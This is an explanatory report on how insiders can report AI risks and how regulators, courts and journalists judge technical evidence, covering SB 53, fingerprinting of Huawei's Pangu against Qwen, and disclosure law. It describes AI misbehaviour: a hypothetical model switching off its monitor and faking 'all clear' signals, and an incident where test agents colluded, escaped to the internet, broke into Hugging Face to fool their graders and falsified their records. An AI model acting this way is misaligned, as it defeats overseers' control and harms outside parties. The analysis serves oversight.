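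Jones's correspondence, unlike the images, could show that Microsoft had known of his complaint for months, whether or not it agreed with him. He had spent three months raising the problem, and Microsoft had at first told him to take it to OpenAI. According to his letter to the board, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete an open letter to OpenAI that he had posted on LinkedIn in December 2023. Microsoft replied publicly that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels.

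### Behaviour that disappears

Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the published prompts. Anyone who first tried those prompts the following week could not reproduce the results. Microsoft was right to act, but fixing a fault promptly may also remove the evidence of it. An investigator who arrives later cannot easily tell a fixed fault from one that never existed.

Developers can change a model's behaviour without telling anyone, by updating the model or adding a separate filter. They also withdraw old models, and Cen and colleagues note that this can prevent anyone from examining the version that caused the problem. Outsiders never had access to unreleased models. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, stayed with their owners, and regulators could go on testing them for years. The nearest equivalent for a model is to keep the old weights together with the system prompt,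 filters and settings, which normally only the developer can do. Models may also act differently when there are signs of testing, so a test that finds no misbehaviour does not rule it out in ordinary use.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Outsiders can learn far more about how a company built a model if they have its weights. On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. The licence of Qwen2.5-14B allows this if the new developer gives credit, but Huawei had allegedly given none and had allegedly described the model as its own work.

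The accusation rests on a statistical fingerprint. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, look at attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others in a text. Every layer of the model has four tables of attention weights, named Q, K, V and O. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each table, which measures how widely they spread. This gives four curves per model, with one value for each layer.
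2. Rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A value of 1 means that the shapes are identical.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known history. The method matched an Nvidia model to the Llama model Nvidia had made it from, and one of Alibaba's own models to the smaller one Alibaba had enlarged. This enlarging technique is called upcycling, and the group accused Huawei of using it.

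A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but the paper does not establish how often unrelated models would score that high. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so two curves can resemble each other by chance more easily than the correlation implies. Yoon and colleagues also wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", which goes well beyond their data because comparing weights cannot show what the contributors knew.

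Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, The Star, 2025). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had licensed and marked all such components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that critics also accused Huawei of repackaging Qwen's code and architecture. A company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights, so evidence of shared code would not settle the dispute.

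A month later, *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) introduced a stronger test. It argues that earlier fingerprints lack a proper measure of statistical significance and sometimes match models that merely learned from similar data. One established method gave a similarity above 0.8 for early layers of two unrelated models.

Zhang's own method starts from the vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers for every word or word fragment it can read, and in these two models each list has 5,120 positions. Zhang took the 101,486 fragments that both vocabularies contain and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If the models are unrelated, the rotation should be random. If one grew out of the other, each position in one model should correspond to a single position in the other. The score, c, measures how closely the rotation fits the best such pairing,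 and a perfect fit scores 5,120. The chance that n positions would reach a score of c by luck is roughly at most

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible pairings and corrects for picking the best one. Under this formula, unrelated models should almost never score above about 280. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862, which puts p below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

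The exact p-value is unreliable. Zhang concedes that rounding errors could make the true value much larger, although it would still be tiny. In a control experiment, models that began training from the same random numbers matched even when they were trained on different texts, while models trained on the same texts from different random numbers did not. The test therefore detects only a shared starting point and does not show who copied whom. To establish that, Zhang relied mainly on dates, since Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B.

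An insider could in principle provide evidence of a model's origin that its weights cannot. By 6 July an anonymous letter about Pangu was circulating on Chinese forums. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest from a US research group, summarises it as a former employee's allegation that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, but the letter, *盘古之殇* by hw-whistleblower (2025), presents its author as a current member of the Pangu team. To prove this, the author names the laboratory's managers and describes working Saturdays in Suzhou, with afternoon tea and on one occasion crayfish. Colleagues could check these details, which make it more likely that the author knew the laboratory but are not evidence of where the weights came from.

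HonestAGI reported messages from several more people who said they were on the team. A copy of its page, which sweetsky123 uploaded as *LLM-Fingerprint* after the original disappeared, says the group could not confirm who they were. The page also cites insiders' posts saying that the team had changed the model's vocabulary, which would explain why it differs from Qwen's. But anyone could already see that the vocabularies differed. An insider's account would gain much more support from a detail that outsiders didn't know but could then find in the weights.

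There is strong evidence that the two models share weights, but only weak evidence about who at Huawei knew. The case was still attracting attention in March 2026, when the head of Huawei's Pangu work left the company, as DigiTimes reported. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculations at the time. They have since built a public tool for such comparisons, which reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with copying. It cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the new model inherits no weights. All these methods also require the models' weights, which the makers of most leading American models do not publish.

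### Deception as a reportable event

Under one clause of SB 53, a company must report a model's behaviour itself, so an employee doesn't have to trace that behaviour to a design decision or to anyone's intent. The clause covers the category of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. In FindLaw's text of the act, such an incident occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

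Switching off a monitor subverts the developer's monitoring, but it is not necessarily deceptive. If the tester's model stopped the monitor with an ordinary command that appeared in the log, the model hid nothing. It would be deceptive if the model then sent the "all clear" signals that the monitor normally sends. To tell which happened, the tester would need a transcript of what the model did and a record of what it reported to the people or software overseeing it.

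A false report can also be a mistake. The act's definitions do not say what makes a technique deceptive, and a company could argue that a model has no intentions and so cannot deceive. Under that reading, the clause would cover almost nothing. A more workable reading would treat false reports as deceptive if they serve to defeat the controls. Suppose the model gives a false report in 30 of 100 jobs where a true one would lead the monitor to block it, and in none of 100 jobs where a true one would have no consequences. Ordinary error would be a poor explanation for that pattern.

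An experiment like this is an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so its results do not count as an incident. The exclusion is sensible, because developers would otherwise have to report every time their own testers succeeded in eliciting deception, and might test less. But the tester therefore needs at least one case from elsewhere. Deception during the model's work for her colleagues would qualify. A test with another purpose, such as measuring how well the model writes code, would probably qualify too if the model deceived its overseers during it. A test plan written beforehand would help to show that purpose. Once she has such a case, she can still use the experiment to argue that the deception in it was no accident.

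The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet. The deception has to make a disaster causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, but the act sets no baseline for comparison. The natural baseline is the risk if the controls had worked. Faking one "all clear" signal while renaming files on an isolated computer would hardly change that risk. It would matter far more if the model had access to the controls of a power grid, or if the same trick would work against every monitor the company uses. She therefore has to describe the model's permissions and the remaining safeguards, including the second monitor that is off on the research cluster. The transcript contains none of this information, most of which is in the company's records.

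An employee responsible for managing such risks may be able to report the danger directly. Any other employee would have to report that the company broke the law by failing to notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. She needs good grounds to believe that it was an incident, that the company had known about it for more than 15 days, and that it had not reported it. LawAI notes that these reports may not be open to the public, so she may have to rely on what the company tells its staff about whether it reported the incident. A model's outputs can hardly ever prove what the company knew, but if she e-mailed the transcript to her manager on the day she found it, she has a dated record of when the company learned of the incident.

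## Who can judge the technical evidence

The tester now has transcripts of her 100 runs, a note of the settings and a dated e-mail to her manager. Before any of this has an effect, somebody has to pass it to a suitable person, check that the records are genuine, work out what they mean, find out whether the behaviour recurs, and decide what to do. Her report can fail at any of these steps even if everything in it is true.

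### From arrival to decision

Intake staff mostly sort reports by urgency. A clerk who usually handles complaints about unpaid wages may read "monitor stopped in 3 of 100 runs" and not know whether to call someone tonight or file it for next month. The clerk needs to know what to ask, such as whether staff already use the model and which systems it can reach, but does not need to understand how models work.

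The recipient then has to verify that the transcripts are what the tester says they are. The company's own copy would usually settle this, so an agency that can demand it has a large advantage. A newspaper can't demand it and will probably look for a second employee who has seen the same records.

A layperson is most likely to go wrong in interpreting the transcripts. For example, a transcript might show that a model's command stopped the monitor. The model may have targeted the monitor, or it may have closed every idle program to free memory while the monitor happened to be idle. It may take someone who knows the setup to tell which happened. Repeating the test would help, but if the model is unreleased, only the company has it. Finally, a decision requires authority, which an agency may lack if the danger breaks no law.

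| Recipient | How it gets the company's records | Whose expertise it relies on | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | By demand, where a statute allows it | Its own staff, often lawyers, or hired specialists | Whether to investigate, sue or fine |
| Court | Through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial | Experts whom the two sides pay | Who wins the case |
| Journalist | From sources | Academics, and the sources themselves | Whether to publish |
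| Company board | By asking | The company's own staff | Whether to stop using the model |

The board has the best access and could stop the model the same day, but it normally learns about technical matters from the managers whose decision is in question. SB 53 helps a little. LawAI explains that the law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic risk and to update their directors every quarter on those reports and the company's response. A director who learns from an update that a monitor is off can order a check. But unless the board hires outsiders, the person who checks may work for the manager who turned the monitor off.

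### Getting evidence through a court

A court can order an unwilling company to hand over records. Cen and colleagues examined requests for such records in cases about AI and older automated systems, and found that many cases ended before trial because the claimants could not get the decisive facts. The company argues that the claimant has not shown why she needs to look inside the system, but she cannot show this without looking inside. Even if she overcomes that argument, the company can object that the material is a trade secret, that it contains other users' private data, or that producing it would cost too much. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

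Their best example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant its source code, reasoning that the published descriptions and validation studies were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access to the same program, noting that its developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The New Jersey defendant could also point to a similar program, FST, whose code another court had earlier made public. An audit had found that FST left out some of the DNA data, which its documentation did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. But courts refused access in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues found.

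A claimant who wins access still has to pay for computing time and for someone who can use it. Independent experts are scarce because so many specialists work for AI companies. A specialist who recently worked for the defendant, or hopes to, makes a poor independent witness, which excludes much of a small field.

Claimants face another obstacle when the company they are suing did not build the model. Shane Jones complained about Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which used a model made by OpenAI. If he had sued Microsoft, OpenAI would not have been a party, and courts protect non-parties more strongly against demands for evidence. Employees of AI developers mostly avoid this problem, but it is much worse for a nurse or a benefits officer whose employer bought the system from someone else.

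An insider can identify specific records to request. A company can easily resist a request for "all records about safety", but a judge would find it harder to refuse a request for the log of one run on a particular date from somebody who saw it. The company may also not have to disclose its most sensitive material. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a claimant without the model's weights might learn as much from querying the model, if she also has user logs and enough computing power.

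### US rules on expert and machine-made evidence

Evidence in a federal trial must also satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence, whereas a newspaper, a board or an agency deciding whether to investigate can rely on whatever it finds convincing. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

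The tester's transcript is easier to admit because she offers it as a record of what happened, not as an opinion. Under Rule 901, she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the transcript is genuine, and her testimony that she ran the test would normally be enough. The company might reply that anyone can fake a transcript with AI. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a draft rule for such disputes. The tester would have to prove that the transcript was more likely than not genuine, but only if the company first produced evidence of fabrication. The committee, which Furman chairs, sees no need to adopt the rule yet, partly because judges rarely encounter the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a challenge over a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*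 (2026).

The rules have a gap when AI does an expert's work. Suppose the tester's lawyer has 2,000 transcripts and asks a model to count those in which the monitor went off. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the count, but it is unclear whether the rule applies if the witness is an assistant who only typed in the request. The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements in both situations and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result. It would also apply if the company offered an AI's analysis of its own logs.

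The draft's caution is reasonable, especially for rare events. If the true rate is 3%, 60 of the 2,000 transcripts contain a shutdown. A model that correctly flags all 60 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,940 adds about 39 false positives, so about two in five of its flags are wrong. A specialist could correct this by reading the 99 flagged transcripts, but the assistant could not.

Neither draft is close to taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May 2026 to study both further, and that its parent committee also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for Rule 707 more than three years away. Officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.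 For now, each judge has to decide how far the existing rules apply.

### What reporters look for

Investigative reporters tend to think that e-mails and human decisions prove more than code. The New York Times' account of the warnings to OpenAI's executives relies mainly on the messages, which readers can follow without technical training. A reporter can check an e-mail with another recipient, without rerunning a model.

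The reporters are right about stories that concern what a company knew. But people can only write e-mails about things they have noticed. Finding what FST left out took an audit of the code, and someone with technical knowledge still has to judge whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies, or agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Instead, many of them found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. OpenAI had its own security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. These dates support Daniel Kokotajlo's statement to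 the New York City Council that OpenAI took days to discover the attack.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR acted here as an outside evaluator, meaning an independent organisation with access to test a model or investigate an incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they had to work with:

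- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credit, but no fee

METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. METR could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not test whether they would do it again if one condition changed.

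METR's August report established that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It also gave a better account of the motive than The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which was published in the weeks after the attack and describes the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for it. METR could learn this only because it had the agents' written reasoning.

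The investigation also shows how hard each step is, even with the company's help. Authentication was difficult because some agents had falsified their own records, making it look as if they had run a different command. METR found such falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The examples were all small and easy to spot, and METR saw no sign of anything more ambitious, though it could not rule it out. A genuine company transcript can therefore be wrong about what the model did.

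METR also depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could not use these to estimate what share of the agents took part, because the search left out most of those that did not. METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

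No one could have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR's agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. METR checked what it could by hand, but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

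The human investigators also misread the messages at first, taking a recurring label for a phase of a joint project. On their third visit, more than two weeks after the first, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers. A generalist at a state agency who received the same files by post might never have found out.

The agreement between METR and OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about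 discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Inspectors with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about that.

A regulator therefore cannot determine from METR's report whether anyone at OpenAI was careless. An investigator could start with OpenAI's own account, which says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. According to the same account, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or realise how much the communication mattered. The investigator would need e-mails and interviews to find out who told whom.

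### California's two offices and the EU's tool

Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, while employees who want to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law must go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI finds this separation odd and urges the two state offices to work closely together. The separation could do real damage in the tester's case. Suppose her company tells the Office of Emergency Services that a second monitor contains the problem, and her colleague tells the Attorney General that the second monitor is off where most of the jobs run. Neither report would look alarming without the other.

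LawAI also doubts that either office has the expertise it needs. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline serves every industry and refers callers to the appropriate authority, which helps little if no authority can interpret a transcript. The offices could hire specialists or borrow them from universities. They may also lack the power to act on a danger that breaks no law, which is harder to fix because it takes legislation. SB 53 requires both offices to publish yearly summaries of the reports they review, starting in January 2027, so the public should soon learn whether employees are using the law.

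The EU has a single channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report securely to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the legal journal eucrim, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it is competent to handle the case, and three months to report on follow-up, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI advises that the office can assess a concern even if it is not a violation of the law. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, with independent experts if necessary, which on paper is more access than METR had at OpenAI.

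However, three months is a long time in this industry. METR published its report four weeks after OpenAI agreed to the investigation, and the attack had lasted only a few days. If a developer withdraws the model during those three months, the office may have nothing left to test, so its most urgent task after receiving a whistleblower's report is to order the company to preserve the model and its logs.

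AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, found no published figures on reports under the AI Act as of early 2026, a few months after the tool opened. According to the company, the Commission's channel for the law on dominant digital platforms received 20 reports in 2024, and its antitrust channel receives about 100 messages a year. If the AI channel receives similar numbers, the office could read every report carefully.

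### A whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office for the AI industry, modelled partly on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which they credit with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They recommend that the office offer rewards, protection, anonymity, and advice for people still deciding whether to come forward, and that it have enough staff and money to process tips. Their evidence mainly concerns what brings whistleblowers forward. Processing tips is the harder problem when the evidence is technical, and they say they did not study how an office should do it.

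They suggest paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that the SEC pays. Money played a part in 27% of their thirty cases even though rewards were rarely available, so offering them would probably persuade some people to speak who would otherwise keep quiet. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the reward for each would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. A senior AI researcher could easily lose more than that if she were dismissed before her shares vested. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a copy of its scheme would pay nothing for a single violation of SB 53. And if a danger involves no violation of the law, there is no penalty to share. A fixed payment for useful information would suit such cases better, though somebody would have to decide what counts as useful.

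Anonymity encourages people to report but makes their evidence harder to judge. An investigator who reads the tester's transcripts will want to ask whether the monitor was idle, but can't question a tester who sent an anonymous letter. Beri and Baker would let people report through a lawyer or an online platform, and investigators could question them through either one. But if only four people ran the test, the company may guess who reported it as soon as investigators ask for the log.

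The advice may be the most useful part of the proposal. Beri and Baker intend it for people who are in distress or unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. An adviser with technical training could also tell the tester to record the model version and count her failed attempts before she loses access. An hour of advice at that stage could save an investigator weeks of work. Some of the advisers would have to be engineers, and the office would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

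A designated channel would also bring similar cases to the same people. After reading twenty reports about monitoring, an investigator will know what a harmless shutdown of monitoring looks like, whereas fifty state offices with one report each would have no earlier cases to compare. But a weak or hostile office could bury every report, so the law should also protect whistleblowers who report to other agencies. Those who hear nothing from the first office could then report elsewhere.

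The office could investigate without asking employees for copied files. The tester could describe what she saw in an interview and say which run to look for, and inspectors could then read the company's own log on its premises. The company would have difficulty disputing the authenticity of its own log, and the inspectors would see the 97 ordinary runs along with the 3 shutdowns. METR's visits show that supervised inspection can work when a company is willing. But a company could delete the log between the interview and the visit, so the office would need the power to order the company to preserve it before the visit and to punish anyone who disobeyed. The office might also have to accept copies when an employee has good reason to fear that the originals will disappear.

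### Too many tips, and too few

One objection is that weak tips would overwhelm such an office, particularly if it offered money. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It could dismiss most of those two people's tips without much thought, but language models now let anyone produce a thousand different and technically plausible complaints in an afternoon.

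Suppose an AI office receives 500 tips a year, of which 20 are serious. At two hours each, a first reading takes 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. If the reader passes on 90% of the serious tips and 10% of the others, investigators receive 18 serious tips and 48 weak ones. If each takes a specialist four weeks, the 66 files would occupy about six people all year. A government can afford that. Most of the staff time goes to the second stage, so better screening would save more than discouraging people from writing. The office would still miss two serious tips a year, which is a reason to let people add to a report after it is rejected.

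The estimate leaves out investigations as large as METR's into the Hugging Face incident, which took three specialists and $400,000 of computing to answer seven questions, with the company's cooperation. An office could perhaps manage a few of those a year, so it would have to choose carefully which incidents to investigate.

Whistleblowers cannot replace regulation. Beri and Baker describe whistleblower programmes as a "force multiplier" for other rules. A tip comes only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and is willing to take the risk. An office that waited for tips would hear nothing about a company whose staff were loyal or frightened, so inspectors need the right to look without one. METR has also called for companies to log incidents of misbehaviour by their models systematically and to open the most serious to deeper investigation. If OpenAI had kept such a log in May,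 and the people handling the incident of 5 July had read it, they would have known about the message board before the tests resumed. Employees would still need to report incidents that a company left out of its log.

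## What an employee may disclose, and to whom

An employee who reports something that her company left out of its log has to decide what to hand over. The best evidence for a claim about a model may reveal a trade secret, create a security risk or show people how to misuse the model, and occasionally it does all three. The law also treats the same file differently depending on who receives it, so she should work out who will get her evidence before she copies anything.

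### Proof and danger

| Material | What it can prove | Harm if it spreads | What would often serve instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do; whether it shares an origin with another model | Very high: anyone could run the model without safeguards | The exact version, and a request to preserve it |
| Training code and designs | How the company built the model | High: saves a competitor a great deal of research | A description of the decision in question, and where the file is |
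| Training data | Copying, or use of private records | Varies: may expose other people's data | A list of sources and a few samples |
| Transcripts of dangerous answers | That the model gives dangerous help | High: may work as instructions | Scores and a specialist's opinion, without the steps |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | That the safeguards fail | High until the company fixes them | The failure rate, with the prompt only for those who will test it |
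| Transcripts of other misbehaviour | What the model did | Usually low | Counts, settings and run numbers |
| E-mails and minutes | What the company knew | Usually low | Dates, senders and recipients |

The material that is most dangerous to disclose is seldom the most useful as evidence. E-mails are usually the best evidence of what a company knew, and they would help a competitor or a terrorist much less than a model's weights would. Some e-mails may contain advice from the company's lawyers, which is usually privileged, so an employee should ask her own lawyer before passing those on. Weights would let an investigator repeat a test, but an investigator with legal powers can use the company's copy, and nobody can recall weights once they reach the internet.

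Disclosing a transcript can cause the harm it is evidence of. If a model writes a correct protocol for making a dangerous virus, sharing the transcript as proof also shares the protocol. The employee can instead report that two specialists read the answer and found no important mistakes, and say where the file is. Prompts that defeat safeguards resemble flaws in ordinary software, which security researchers commonly report to the maker first and publish after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. That works for a model on the company's own servers, but the company cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

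For a first report, a summary is usually enough. The tester could give the model version, the date and the setup, and say that the model switched off its monitor in 3 of 100 runs and that her managers carried on. But she has to be specific. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the people who signed the 2024 open letter calling for a right to warn gave few details. They blamed their confidentiality agreements, and that may well have been the reason, but readers had nothing to check. Even a short summary can contain a trade secret, since a competitor might want to know how often an unreleased model fails.

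With a pointer, such as the numbers of the 100 runs, investigators know which records to ask for. If the employee also provides a hash of each record, the company will find it much harder to alter them undetected. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct a long transcript from its hash. If she gives an official 100 hashes and the company later produces only 97 transcripts, or edits one, the official can tell. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since she made the hash, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. Even a harmless change of format would break the match.

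Pointers to a company's records are useful only to people who can obtain those records. Recipients who cannot, such as journalists, therefore need the most information from the employee, and the law protects her least when she discloses to them.

### Trade secret immunity

An employee who discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and, in serious cases, a criminal charge. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given some whistleblowers immunity from both since 2016. LawAI quotes the provision, which the tester can work through in three steps.

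1. Who receives the secret. It must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. She may reach the official directly or through someone else. A director of her company, an outside evaluator and a reporter are all outside the list.
2. How she discloses it. She must do so in confidence, so a public hearing or a post on a website would not count.
3. Why she discloses it. It must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

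Under the act's separate rule for lawsuits, she can include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which means the court keeps it from the public.

The third step is the hard one for an AI employee. Suppose her company has broken no law, but the tester has good grounds to think that the 3 shutdowns point to a catastrophic risk, and she sends the transcripts to California's Attorney General. SB 53 forbids the company to fire her for this if she is one of the staff it covers. But she is not reporting a suspected violation, so on a plain reading she has no immunity under the federal act, and the company could sue her over the transcripts. She could reasonably argue that the suit is retaliation under SB 53, but a state law may not be enough to stop a claim under a federal one.

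She can reduce the risk in two ways. The first is to look for a violation of law, ideally with a lawyer. A suspected violation is enough, and the company may be violating SB 53 if its published framework promises to keep monitors running. The word "solely" still leaves some doubt about a disclosure meant both to report the violation and to warn of the danger. The second is to leave the secrets out, since an official can understand that a model switched off a monitor without seeing the monitor's source code.

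The immunity also has limits that apply in every industry. It covers liability under trade secret law, so it doesn't by itself stop an employer from firing an employee who discloses. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the material. It may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, for taking company documents and giving them to his lawyer. Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case under the new act, but the judge refused because nobody had yet established what was in the documents or whether he meant to use them only to report a violation. An employee can prove that purpose more easily if she takes a few relevant pages rather than boxes of documents.

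### Confidentiality agreements

A contract can restrict much more than trade secret law does. A nondisclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based only on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign both. Anyone who refused stood to lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that they had already earned. The agreement also barred people who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. After press reports revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the disputed provisions, and said it would remove them from future contracts. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose the equity, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

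OpenAI changed its contracts because of bad publicity, but as Bullock and Arnold point out, its promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the original terms. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. An employee deciding whether to speak cannot count on that, and the threat of a lawsuit alone may keep her quiet.

Lawyers for some of the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to prove that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that witnesses in internal investigations had to sign,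 although the SEC knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower reward.

Rule 21F-17 is strong, but it covers only communication with the SEC. It helps if a company misled investors about the safety of its models, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to tell the Attorney General about a model that switches off its monitor. A company can comply by adding a sentence that permits contact with the SEC and leaving the rest of the agreement unchanged.

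The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by providing that an employee's rights under the act "may not be waived or altered" by a contract, a policy or a condition of employment. But Gitau and colleagues note that this protects her only once she has made a protected disclosure, and does not forbid the company to give her an agreement that appears to prohibit one. They recommend adding a ban on such agreements, modelled on Rule 21F-17. They are right to, because an employee who reads that she may tell nobody will often believe it. The act's waiver clause also concerns contracts, so it would not clearly settle the problem with trade secret law.

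California already has such a ban. In FindLaw's text of SB 53, a frontier developer may not even make a rule or contract that prevents its covered employees from making the disclosures the act protects. It must also tell them of their rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing at least once a year. On this point the state law is stronger than the federal bill, but it would not prevent every agreement like OpenAI's, because a clause against disparaging the company in public does not block a report to the Attorney General.

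### Who may receive a report

SB 53 and the federal bill each list the people to whom an employee may report. The lists overlap only partly.

| Recipient | On SB 53's list? | On the federal bill's list? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Stop the work, or pass the report up |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers must have one | Only if it reaches someone with authority to investigate | Investigate and inform the directors |
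| Board | Not by name | Not by name | Overrule management |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | No | Sue over breaches of SB 53 |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes, if it regulates or enforces the law | Varies; the SEC can demand records |
| Congress | Not by name | Yes, any member or committee | Hold hearings; committees can issue subpoenas |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Interpret the evidence, and run tests if the company allows it |
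| Press | No | No | Publish |

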